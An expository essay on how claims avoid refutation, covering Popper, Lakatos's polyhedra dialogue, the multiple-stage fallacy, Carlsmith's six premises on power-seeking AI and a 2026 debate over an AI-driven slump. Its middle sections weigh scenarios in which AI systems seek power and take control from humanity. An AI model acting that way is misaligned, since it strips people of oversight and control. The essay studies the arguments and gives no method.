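# What Would Prove You Wrong? Refutation Conditions and Shifting Definitions in Arguments about AI Risk

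## What it takes to refute a claim

A refutation condition is an observation that a person says would show their claim to be false. People who make predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes offer such conditions, and the arguments that follow are often about what the original words meant. Suppose a critic claims that no computer program can do original mathematics, and a program then proves a theorem that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for decades. The critic replies that the program only combined known techniques, which does not count as original work. The critic's wording and confidence haven't changed, but the claim rules out less than it seemed to.

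The critic may have meant the invention of new concepts by "original" all along, and merely worded the first statement carelessly. Or the critic may have made a definitional retreat, which means saving a claim from a counterexample by changing what its words mean, without saying so or conceding anything. The two can be hard to tell apart from the outside.

Similar disputes arise over larger claims. In these debates, doom means human extinction or permanent loss of control caused by AI. Takeoff means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or the speed at which that happens. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's mind about a larger claim. For someone who expects doom only because they expect a fast takeoff, the speed of takeoff is a crux. Doom would come too late to settle an argument, so people who disagree about it have to look for earlier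 signs and agree on what they mean. Philosophers of science have long studied how evidence bears on contested claims, mostly with examples from physics, astronomy and mathematics.

### What a theory forbids

In *Falsifiability*, the fourth chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Karl Popper (1934) started from the idea that a scientific theory has to forbid something. He called a theory falsifiable if at least one conceivable statement of particular fact, such as "there is a black swan on this lake today", contradicts it. He called such statements the theory's potential falsifiers, and held that the theory asserts only that they are false. "All swans are white" forbids the black swan on the lake but leaves open whether the lake has any swans. By the same measure, the claim that AI will change the economy forbids almost nothing, while the claim that AI will push unemployment in the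 United States above ten percent by a given date forbids a great deal.

A theory can be falsifiable before anyone tests it. To consider it falsified, Popper required a reproducible effect, not just a few stray observations. A single screenshot of a chatbot doing something supposedly impossible would not meet this standard, but a test that anyone can repeat might.

Popper thought that a theory's wording does not show whether it can be refuted. His opponents were the conventionalists, philosophers who regarded the laws of nature as human conventions, closer to definitions than to discoveries. He granted them that one person can use a set of sentences as a testable theory while another uses the same sentences as disguised definitions. The difference lies in what people do when evidence seems to contradict the theory. They can add an ad hoc hypothesis, meaning one invented for the occasion, modify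 a definition, or question the experimenter's competence or honesty. If those fail, they can question the acumen of a theorist who does not yet see how the theory will one day explain the awkward fact. Popper called these moves conventionalist stratagems. He wrote in *Science as Falsification* that such a rescue is always possible but lowers the theory's scientific status.

Popper's remedy was a set of rules that scientists decide to follow. Under one of them, an added hypothesis is acceptable only if it makes the whole system easier to test. Pauli's exclusion principle, which bars any two electrons in an atom from sharing the same state, passed. In Popper's view, the contraction hypothesis of FitzGerald and Lorentz failed. It held that moving bodies shrink by just the amount needed to explain why Michelson and Morley had not detected the Earth's motion through space. Adolf Grünbaum later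 pointed out that this hypothesis was testable after all, so Popper had misjudged it. Popper was more permissive about definitions than his reputation suggests. He allowed people to change a definition when the change is useful, provided that they treat the result as a modified theory and examine it again as if it were new. He forbade changing how a term is used without saying so.

Popper also wanted to use falsifiability to separate science from everything else, and many philosophers reject that use of it. John Norton argues, in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, that good science is distinguished by the strength of the evidence for it. This dispute matters less for arguments about AI. Even if a claim about takeoff isn't scientific, it is worth asking whether the person making it would notice if it were false.

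### Where the blame can go

Even a person with no wish to dodge has a choice about what to give up. The French physicist Pierre Duhem noticed this in physics, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine later extended it to knowledge in general. Let C be the core claim, let A₁ to Aₙ be the auxiliary assumptions needed to get a prediction out of it, and let O be the predicted observation. Then:

(C ∧ A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ) → O

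If O fails to occur, what follows is

¬(C ∧ A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ), which is the same as ¬C ∨ ¬A₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬Aₙ.

When a prediction fails, at least one of the claims behind it is false, but logic doesn't settle which. Consider the claim that training tends to give AI systems goals that their makers did not intend. To predict that a safety test will catch a system acting on such a goal, one must also assume that present systems are capable enough to have goals and that the test would reveal them. If the test finds nothing, a defender of the claim can blame either assumption. Sceptics can also blame an assumption. Someone who holds that language models cannot reason predicts that a model will fail a certain puzzle, and when the model solves it, the sceptic can reply that the puzzle was in its training data. Both replies may be true. One can also doubt that the prediction failed. *A Critique of Popper's Views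 on Scientific Method* points out that a certain refutation would require certainty about the evidence against the theory, which nobody has. How much to blame each claim is a question of probability, which the psychologist Paul Meehl and various Bayesian philosophers took up.

In *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, Imre Lakatos (1978) told a story about how far this freedom can go. A follower of Newton calculates the path of a newly discovered planet, and when the planet strays from it, he proposes that an unseen second planet is pulling it off course. Astronomers build a bigger telescope and find no such planet, so he proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides it. A satellite finds no cloud, so he proposes that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. At no stage does he consider giving up Newton's theory. Popperians liked to ask Marxists what event would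 make them abandon Marxism. Lakatos, who had been Popper's colleague in London, answered that some Newtonians would have been just as baffled by the same question about Newton's theory.

### Progressive and degenerating programmes

Lakatos concluded that we should judge a series of theories over time, which he called a research programme. The theories share a hard core of commitments that supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that supporters change to preserve the core. For Newtonians, the hard core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The belt held everything else they needed to make a prediction, including assumptions about the number of planets and how light behaves in the atmosphere. Lakatos did not fault supporters for keeping the core, and judged a programme by what the changes to the belt achieved. A programme is progressive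 if the changes lead to predictions of new facts and observers then find at least some of those facts. It is degenerating if the changes only explain away old failures, or if the new predictions keep failing.

The discovery of Neptune is the standard example of successfully defending a theory by changing another assumption, and the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lakatos, Imre* uses it too. By the 1840s Uranus had drifted from the orbit astronomers had calculated for it. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept Newton's laws and dropped the assumption that no large planet lay further out. Le Verrier worked out where the planet had to be, and in September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found it within about one degree of that position.

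Thirteen years later Le Verrier tried the same approach with Mercury. The planet's closest point to the Sun was shifting forward slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed, and he suggested that unseen matter inside its orbit was responsible. Astronomers named the supposed planet Vulcan and searched for it for decades. Several people reported sightings, but none were confirmed. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the shift without an extra planet. Both times, Le Verrier had defended Newton's theory by proposing unseen matter and saying where to look for it, and only by looking could astronomers learn that he was right the first time and wrong the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, Lakatos nevertheless thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory until Einstein offered a better one, since a single persistent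 anomaly did not outweigh its record.

A theory fails in a worse way when it predicts nothing at all. The naturalist Philip Gosse proposed in 1857 that God had created the rocks with the fossils already in them. Any fossil is consistent with this, so unlike the existence of the planet Vulcan, it can't be tested by looking. Lakatos made a related criticism of Marxism. He said it had made bold predictions, such as that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrial society, and that when these failed, Marxists devised explanations after the event. When people defend a theory from a counterexample by changing what its words mean, Lakatos called this a "content-decreasing (linguistic) reinterpretation", which removes the contradiction only in a semantic sense.

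Lakatos set no time limit, and this is the main weakness of his scheme. Paul Feyerabend, his friend and critic, objected by asking, "why not wait a bit longer?" In *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, Branahl (2024) responds to this objection by adding a neutral category for programmes that make no empirical progress because the means to test them do not yet exist. The obstacle must be outside the programme, such as limited instruments or budgets, so a run of wrong predictions does not qualify. Many claims about powerful AI are in roughly this position because the systems they describe do not exist yet, though that also makes it easy to say "too early to tell".

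Critics can also dismiss a research programme too early. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with encouragement from Lakatos, judged that attempts to explain group differences in IQ scores by environment formed a degenerating programme. In 1987 James Flynn published evidence of large rises in scores from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead. Lakatos held that people can honestly stay with a degenerating programme and try to turn it round, as long as they keep the record of its failures public.

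### Counterexamples to V − E + F = 2

Astronomers rescued Newton's theory by changing assumptions about the world. In arguments about AI, people more often change the meaning of a word, and an older study by Lakatos is a better guide to that. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, Lakatos (1963) imagined a teacher and his pupils discussing polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. They had noticed that V − E + F = 2, where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and a tetrahedron, the pyramid with four triangular faces, gives 4 − 6 + 4 = 2.

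The teacher offers a proof that goes back to the French mathematician Cauchy. The teacher imagines that the solid is hollow, with a surface of thin rubber, then cuts out one face and stretches the rest flat on the blackboard. This lowers F by one, so it remains to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network. Next, the teacher draws diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. The teacher then takes the triangles away one at a time. Each step removes either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and one corner, so the total still doesn't change. A single triangle is left, for which 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

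Then a pupil called Alpha describes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. For the two cubes together, corners minus edges plus faces is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. *Concepts, Methods, & Heuristics in Proofs and Refutations* (Downing, 2019) lists the characters' responses to such a counterexample. The first is surrender, which means dropping the formula.

Another pupil, Delta, calls the hollow cube a monster and denies that it is a polyhedron. He says a polyhedron is a single surface, and Alpha has shown the class two, one inside the other. Alpha responds with two tetrahedra joined along one edge, which form a single surface and give 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. Delta then adds that exactly two faces must meet at every edge. This is monster-barring, which means keeping the wording of a claim but narrowing the definition of its subject to exclude each new counterexample. In exasperation, Alpha suggests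 that Delta simply define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, which would end the dispute but leave nothing to investigate. Real mathematicians also argued like Delta. Lakatos quotes Jonquières in his footnotes, who in 1890 dismissed the nested cubes as not really a polyhedron.

Exception-barring is more candid. The defender admits that the hollow cube is a polyhedron and narrows the claim, either by listing the exceptions ("all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels") or by restricting it to a safe class, such as convex solids. But nobody knows whether the list is complete, and it may also exclude too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a cube with a square hole drilled through it. If each of the two pierced faces counts as a single ring-shaped face, the total is 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, so a ban on tunnels excludes a solid that fits the formula.

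In lemma-incorporation, the defender finds the step of the proof that the counterexample breaks and adds that step, or lemma, to the claim as a condition. The hollow cube breaks the stretching step, because removing a face from either cube leaves a surface that will not lie flat. The defender therefore restricts the formula to polyhedra that can be stretched flat after losing a face. In Gregory Currie's notation, the conjecture ∀x(Px → Qx), "every polyhedron obeys the formula", becomes ∀x(P′x → Qx), where P′ combines the premises of the proof. The restriction now comes from the reasons for believing the claim, so it also explains why the hollow cube fails. *Euler's theorem under the microscope* warns that such a repair can come close to circularity and may need further repairs. For example, a cylinder can be stretched flat after losing a circular end, but not after losing its curved side.

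The critic who denied that programs could do original mathematics has the same options. The critic's earlier reply, that the proof was not really original, is monster-barring. An exception-barrer would concede the proof and exclude from the claim any field in which a computer can check every step. To incorporate a lemma, the critic would have to recall why programs seemed incapable of original work. If the reason was that they depend on similar examples in their training data, the new claim is that no program can prove a theorem that lacks close precedents in that data. With this narrower claim, both sides know what to look for next.

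The dialogue also contains an example of good conduct. A pupil points out a fault in the last stage of the proof: removing a triangle from the middle of the network removes a face but no edge or corner. The teacher answers that only triangles on the boundary should be removed. The pupil then finds an order of removing boundary triangles that breaks the network in two and changes the count. The teacher could reply that he had meant only boundary triangles whose removal leaves the network in one piece. He declines, because "intellectual honesty prevents me from making surreptitious changes in my position", and admits that he needs a third version.

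### Qualifications, true Scotsmen and mottes

The British philosopher Antony Flew described two relatives of monster-barring. In *Theology and Falsification* (1950), he told of a man who believes that a gardener tends a clearing in the jungle. As each watch and trap fails to detect the gardener, the man adds that the gardener is invisible, then intangible, then without scent or sound. Flew called this death by a thousand qualifications. The man never officially redefines "gardener", but each qualification removes some of the claim's content until no observation could refute it.

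"No true Scotsman", from Flew's *Thinking About Thinking* (1975), needs only one step. A man is sure that no Scotsman would commit a certain crime. When he reads about a Scotsman who did, he answers that no true Scotsman would. He has turned a claim of fact into a definition without saying what a true Scotsman is, whereas Delta at least states each new definition so that others can attack it.

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named the motte-and-bailey doctrine after a type of castle in which people live on pleasant, poorly defended land (the bailey) and withdraw to a grim tower (the motte) when attackers come. In an example from Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*, a speaker makes the bold claim that reality is socially constructed, then under criticism defends only the modest claim that culture shapes how people sort what they see. This tactic is distinctive because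 the speaker returns to the bold claim once the critic has left.

### When a new definition is right

People often have good reason to change a definition after a counterexample. In 1815 the English physician William Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. But measurements put chlorine's atomic weight at about 35.5. Prout's supporters could answer that the chlorine was not pure, and that no truly pure element has a fractional weight, which sounds like the "no true Scotsman" fallacy.

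They were close to the truth. Lakatos pointed out that "this chlorine is pure" rested on the theory that a gas put through certain purifying procedures (he imagined seventeen) contains only chlorine. Those procedures were chemical, so they did not separate chlorine's two isotopes, atoms that behave almost identically in chemical reactions but differ in weight. Around 1920 Francis Aston separated them by physical means and found weights very close to 35 and 37. Chemists rightly revised what they meant by a pure sample.

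The true Scotsman argument has nothing like Aston's experiment to test it. The new meaning of "pure" implied that a better method of separation would yield whole numbers, and that could have turned out to be false. In a fair revision, the person states the change openly, lowers their confidence where they should, and exposes the new version to a new test that it could fail. About a century passed before Prout's idea got such a test, and for most of that time an honest observer could not have known whether its supporters were defending a discovery or making an excuse. People who argue about AI will seldom have that long, so they need a way to judge a revision when someone makes it.

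## How "show all of these" conditions work

A person can also protect a claim before any evidence arrives, through the wording of its refutation condition. Suppose the critic who denies that programs can do original mathematics promises to concede once a program has proved a famous open theorem, invented a concept that mathematicians adopt, and chosen its own research problem. This is an all-of condition, because every item has to occur. An any-of condition requires only one item, and a k-of-n condition requires a number in between, such as three of five. People have stated all-of conditions for an AI-driven economic slump, and others have bet money on lists of tasks for AI.

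### Many roads and many steps

Two rules named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan govern such lists:

¬(A ∨ B ∨ C) = ¬A ∧ ¬B ∧ ¬C

¬(A ∧ B ∧ C) = ¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ ¬C

If someone argues that an outcome could happen in any of three ways, an opponent has to rule out all three, whereas an argument that the outcome requires three steps fails if any one of them can be blocked. The first kind of argument therefore has a "show all of these" condition even when the person making it isn't trying to avoid refutation.

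Both patterns occur in arguments about doom. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has warned of doom for many years, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to overtake human scientists quickly. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) says this hypothesis has "a disjunctive character", since any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. An opponent therefore has to show that none of them would be enough.

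In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) set out the case for doom in three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be very bad for people, and systems with bad goals will be able to take control. She described two ways the last step could happen, a rapid takeover and a gradual accumulation of power. An opponent can therefore dispute that the systems will pursue goals, that the goals will be very bad, or that either way of taking control would work, but disputing the last step means arguing against both ways. Grace also described what the world might look like if a given step failed. For example, if AI systems learn human values closely enough, a person told only what an agent intends couldn't guess whether it was an AI or a human.

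Blocking a step always defeats the argument that relies on it, but it rules out the outcome only if the outcome cannot happen without that step.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known argument by steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. He estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities.

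| By 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
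| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith was unsure of these numbers. The answer ranged from about 1% with low guesses for the premises to about 40% with high ones, and by May 2022 his estimate had risen above 10%. A reader who now regards the first premise as settled can set it to 100%, which raises the original product to about 8%. Carlsmith also pointed out that the product is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false. Still, he wrote that he would worry a lot less, at least about the next half-century, if he learned that even one of them was false, which is close to an any-of condition on his concern.

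Nate Soares of MIRI thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he observed that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about every step of an n-step argument tend to end up near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's estimate lies between them. Soares's own estimate for the same catastrophe was lower when he divided the argument into more premises. He got 77% from three premises (85%, 95% and 95%) and 69% from off-the-cuff numbers for six.

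Carlsmith had written the three-premise version to guard against this, and it too gave him about 5%. He had also stated the argument in positive terms, as six ways things could turn out fine, with a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares objected that the positive version did not answer his criticism. He was right, because by De Morgan's rule a 5% chance that all six steps occur is the same as a 95% chance that at least one fails. Carlsmith replied that he had meant the positive version mainly to correct for people's habit of giving low probabilities to any claim to seem sceptical.

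### The multiple stage fallacy

Soares was applying an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and put his overall chance at about 2%. Yudkowsky revisited the forecast in *The multiple stage fallacy* after Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets gave 74%. Trump won the nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* allows that a low forecast may have been reasonable in 2015. The more likely mistake was to assume that a candidate who had already passed four stages would still face even odds at each later one.

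Yudkowsky identified three faults in such arguments. People don't revise their beliefs enough when they assume that the earlier stages have happened. They overlook other routes to the outcome, so some of the listed stages may not be needed. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list will make almost anything look unlikely.

None of this makes it wrong to multiply. The equation

P(A ∧ B ∧ C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A ∧ B)

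is always true, where P(B | A) is the probability of B given A, and the trouble lies in the numbers people put into it. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the odds that cryonics will work Yudkowsky had used as an especially bad example, replied that all his probabilities were conditional on the earlier stages. He also asked to see more cases of people using the method before anyone called it a fallacy. That was a reasonable request, since one surprising election can't show that a method usually fails.

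The forecasting company Good Judgment later put Carlsmith's premises to superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports that their overall estimate was 1%, while their median answers for the six premises multiply to only about 0.2%. The gap is in the direction Yudkowsky would expect, so it provides a little more evidence of the bias. It isn't a clean measure, though, because the product of a group's median answers need not equal its median answer to the overall question.

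Listing the steps also shows where the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagreed. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than he did to the first three premises: 80%, 90% and 58%. But they put the chance of a trillion dollars of damage at 25%, against his 65%, and the chance that this would grow into a permanent loss of human power at 5%, against his 40%. Their main disagreement was about what happens after the dangerous systems are in use, which nobody could have learned from the totals of 1% and 5% alone.

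### Survival as the long list

Soares wanted people to apply the same method to survival. He supposed, for example, that humanity needs three things: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If their probabilities are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of getting all three is 22.5%. He developed the idea in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), with a much longer list of things that have to go right in world politics, technical research and the leading AI organisations. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

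This list is open to the objections that Soares had raised against Carlsmith's. Carlsmith pointed out that humanity might not need all three things in the short version to survive, since a research community that isn't very competent might still solve an easy problem. Soares conceded that some items on the longer list could make up for others, and that the items are correlated, because a world able to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the rest. The single variable he named that would defeat his argument is whether humanity will rapidly become much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. That variable is more useful than the list for testing his view.

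Splitting an argument into stages can inflate the estimated risk as easily as shrink it. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, reviewing a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, named five barriers to doom, estimated the chance that each would hold if the earlier ones failed, and arrived at a 2.6% risk. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, objected that this left out other routes to doom, such as deliberate misuse and a gradual loss of control. To show how arbitrary stages can mislead, he imagined someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving each of the next hundred years, only because 99% sounds modest, and so ends up with a 63% chance of extinction. A character in the dialogue *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* makes a related complaint about arguments in which 24 independent things can go wrong. An image generator also has to get many separate things right, from composition to colour,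 but these aren't independent problems for it.

A speaker can exaggerate without multiplying anything, by calling a case disjunctive. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that slightly overestimating the chance of each of many ways to reach an outcome can greatly overestimate the total. If there are six independent ways and each has a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. If someone gives each a 15% chance, which also sounds modest, the chance of at least one rises to 62%.

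How many steps an outcome really requires is an empirical question. Carlsmith gave the example of predicting that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. It would be a mistake not to multiply the probabilities in that case. Some of his own premises are more necessary than others. Almost any story of AI takeover includes enormous damage and a permanent loss of human power, but strong incentives are not strictly necessary, since someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity. He doubted that the stories his premises leave out account for anything close to half of the risk. His conditional probabilities are more vulnerable to Soares's criticism. He replied that he was thinking of revising the fifth premise, because a world that has suffered a trillion dollars of damage from AI may already be close to losing control.

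The forecaster Nuño Sempere complained that people around him treated Soares's reply as settling the matter. A low product of probabilities may come from a biased method, or from an outcome that really does need several things to happen. He thought it sensible to give some weight to both explanations, and he put his own probability of doom at about 10%.

### What each kind of condition is worth

Carlsmith's premises are steps towards an outcome, whereas the items on a sceptic's list are usually signs that the sceptic is wrong. Suppose a sceptic names five independent signs, each with a 70% chance of occurring if the sceptic's claim is false and a 10% chance if it is true. A test's value depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if one claim is true than if the rival claim is true.

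An all-of condition is met only if all five signs occur. The chance of that is 0.7⁵ = 0.16807 if the claim is false and 0.1⁵ = 0.00001 if it is true. If all five occur, the evidence against the claim is 0.16807 / 0.00001, or about 17,000 to 1. The chance that at least one sign is missing is 0.83193 if the claim is false and 0.99999 if it is true. If at least one is missing, the evidence favours the claim by only 0.99999 / 0.83193, or about 1.2 to 1.

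If any one of the five signs is enough to meet the condition, the chance of meeting it is 1 − 0.3⁵ = 0.99757 if the claim is false and 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.40951 if it is true. If the condition requires more than one sign but not all five, the chance of meeting it is the sum of the chances of getting each number of signs that would be enough. For example, the chance of getting at least three signs is the sum of the chances of getting exactly three, four and five, which is 0.83692 if the claim is false and 0.00856 if it is true.

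| Signs required | Chance of meeting the condition if the claim is false | Chance of meeting it if the claim is true | Evidence against the claim if enough signs occur | Evidence for the claim if too few occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 17% | 0.001% | 16,807 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Four | 53% | 0.05% | 1,148 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
| Three | 84% | 0.9% | 98 to 1 | 6.1 to 1 |
| Two | 97% | 8% | 12 to 1 | 30 to 1 |
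| Any one | 99.8% | 41% | 2.4 to 1 | 243 to 1 |

A strict condition almost never rejects a true claim but misses most false ones, while a lenient condition catches nearly every false claim but also rejects many true ones. With these numbers, requiring three of five is a good compromise because it catches 84% of false claims and wrongly rejects fewer than one true claim in a hundred.

Suppose the sceptic starts out 80% confident, or at odds of 4 to 1. Surviving the all-of test multiplies the odds by 1.2 and raises the confidence to 83%. Surviving three-of-five would raise it to 96%. A sceptic who demands all five signs and later claims vindication because not all of them appeared is claiming far more than the test supports. Opponents can also cheat by announcing a refutation as soon as one sign appears, although at least one appears 41% of the time even when the sceptic is right.

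### When the items are linked

So far the signs have been independent, but real ones seldom are. If five independent signs each have a 50% chance of occurring, the chance that all five occur is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If instead the first has a 50% chance and each later one has a 90% chance once those before it have occurred, the chance is 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or about 33%. A list that looks almost impossible to satisfy may therefore be fairly easy to satisfy, because most of the difficulty lies in the first sign.

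Links between the signs also change how strong the evidence is. Suppose the first of the sceptic's five signs still has a 70% chance of occurring if the claim is false and a 10% chance if it is true, but each later sign then follows with a 90% chance in either case. The probability that all five occur is 0.7 × 0.9⁴ = 0.46 if the claim is false and 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.066 if it is true, a ratio of 7 to 1. The first sign alone gives the same ratio, so the other four make the condition harder to meet without adding any evidence.

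The same arithmetic applies to Soares's list. Suppose survival needs ten things to go right, and there is a 20% chance that humanity is competent. If it is, each of the ten has a 95% chance of going right, and if it isn't, each has a 30% chance. Each item then has a 43% chance overall, and multiplying ten of those together would put the chance of survival at about 1 in 4,600. The correct answer is about 12%, almost all of it from the case where humanity is competent. Getting the 20% right matters far more than adding problems to the list.

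### Checking an all-of list

Three checks will expose most bad lists. The first is whether each item is necessary, meaning that it would have to occur if the claim were false. Suppose the critic of mathematical programs adds that a program must also win a major prize. Prize committees have their own rules and prejudices, so a program could do original mathematics for years without winning. If an item has a 50% chance whether or not the claim is true, adding it to the five independent signs halves the chance of refuting a false claim, from 17% to 8%. Meeting the longer list is no stronger evidence than meeting the shorter one. The Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* states the general rule that a conjunction is never more likely than any of its parts, so adding items to a "show all of these" list can never make it easier to satisfy.

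If the items share a cause, the claimant should also name that cause and say how likely it is, as Soares did with competence. Otherwise, a list can look demanding when it repeats one requirement in several forms, or look like overwhelming evidence when it amounts to one observation.

The most revealing check is whether the claimant's confidence drops at all when only some of the signs occur. In the independent example, each sign that occurs counts 7 to 1 against the claim, and each that fails to occur counts 3 to 1 in its favour. If four occur and one does not, the evidence against the claim is 7⁴ / 3, or about 800 to 1. A sceptic who looks only at whether all the signs occurred will count this result as slight support for the claim. Someone using the list honestly would have lost most of their confidence by then, and could have said beforehand how much they would lose after two or three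 signs.

A "show all of these" condition is legitimate when it matches the claim. The claim that at least one important task will remain beyond AI can be refuted only by AI that does every important task. But if that claim survives, it gives no support to the bolder claim that AI will fail at most important tasks. A strict condition also makes sense when acting on a false alarm would be very harmful, provided that people don't treat an unmet condition as evidence of safety.

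Safety engineers often make claims of this form. Suppose an engineer suspects that at least one of an aircraft's twenty critical parts has a fatal defect. To prove the engineer wrong, inspectors must clear all twenty. If each part independently has a 2% chance of such a defect, the chance of at least one is about 33%. That chance should fall to 18% once inspectors have cleared ten parts, and to 2% when only one part is left to check.

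## Five conditions for an AI-driven slump

Nobody knows how many things have to happen before AI can cause an economic slump, but in February 2026 Frank Flight, of the trading firm Citadel Securities, named five. He was replying to Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a fictional memo dated June 2028 that Citrini had published a few days earlier.

### Citrini's spiral

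In the memo, unemployment in the United States has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026. Alap Shah suggested the idea to Citrini, which sells investment research to subscribers, and co-wrote the memo. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* reports that the social media post announcing the memo had 19 million views in a day. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) partly blames the memo for a dip in the stock market that week.

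The crisis starts when companies replace white-collar workers with AI and spend some of the savings on more AI. The displaced workers spend less, and many take worse-paid jobs, which pushes down wages in those jobs too. Companies that sell to consumers then lose revenue, so they cut more staff and buy more AI. Citrini put white-collar workers at half of US employment but about three quarters of discretionary spending, so a fairly small number of layoffs reduces spending a lot. The trouble spreads to investors' loans to software companies, and then to mortgages that banks granted because the borrowers' salaries seemed secure. An ordinary recession eventually corrects its own cause, as when builders who have built too much stop building. Citrini saw no such correction here, because AI would keep getting better and cheaper.

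Citadel Securities (2026) published its reply within days, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, names Flight as its author. Citadel Securities is a market maker, a firm that earns money by standing ready to buy and sell securities. It was writing for its clients, so it is a party to this debate and not a referee, as is Citrini. Flight concluded that AI could cause a sustained fall in demand only if all of these things happened:

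1. Adoption of AI speeds up materially.
2. AI replaces nearly all labour.
3. Governments make no fiscal response, such as payments to people who lose their jobs.
4. Investment absorbs a negligible part of the gains.
5. Computing power grows without constraint.

### Output, spending and "ghost GDP"

Behind the list is an argument from national accounting. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, obeys an equation that is true by definition:

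GDP = C + I + G + NX

Here C is household consumption, I is investment, G is government purchases and NX is exports minus imports. Statisticians count companies' unsold output as investment, so output always equals total spending. Flight inferred that if AI raises output, at least one of the four terms must rise too, and he objected that output cannot grow while total demand collapses.

Suppose an economy produces 100, made up of 70 in consumption, 18 in investment, 15 in government purchases and −3 in net exports. AI then allows companies to produce 104, but laid-off workers cut consumption to 66. For everything to be sold, investment, government purchases and net exports have to add up to 38 instead of 30. If they do, there is no slump, although many workers are worse off. If they stay at 30, final sales are only 96. Companies pile up unsold goods for a while, then cut production to 96.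 The equation holds throughout, so output can't boom while total spending collapses, but both can fall together in a slump.

Citrini invited this objection with the phrase "ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht put ghost GDP first among the scenario's red flags and pointed out that one person's lost revenue is another's saving. Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* credits the economist Guy Berger with the similar point that the wages companies save become profits, lower prices, investment or taxes.

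The phrase is bad accounting, but most of the scenario doesn't depend on it. In the scenario, GDP grows in 2026 while companies invest heavily in AI, and then real (inflation-adjusted) GDP falls for two quarters in a row by the spring of 2027. Both are consistent with the equation. The memo's account of June 2028 is weaker, because Citrini Research describes the output as "still there" a year into a recession.

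Carson Group's *Will AI Lead to a Productivity Boom* argues that if people without jobs stop buying things, companies will have little reason to buy more machines, so they will invest less and leave capacity idle. This makes it hard to believe Citrini's picture of AI spending that keeps rising through a deep recession. It also weakens Flight's argument, which relied partly on investment to make up for lost consumption.

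### Are all five necessary?

Flight defended the first condition by arguing that new technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Companies find them costly to integrate, and regulators intervene. Anil Kashyap, an economist quoted in the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* (2026), agreed that large organisations in Citrini's scenario respond "way, way more quickly than is plausible". Faster adoption is probably necessary for a crisis by 2028, but not for every AI-driven slump, because steady adoption over twenty years could displace just as many people.

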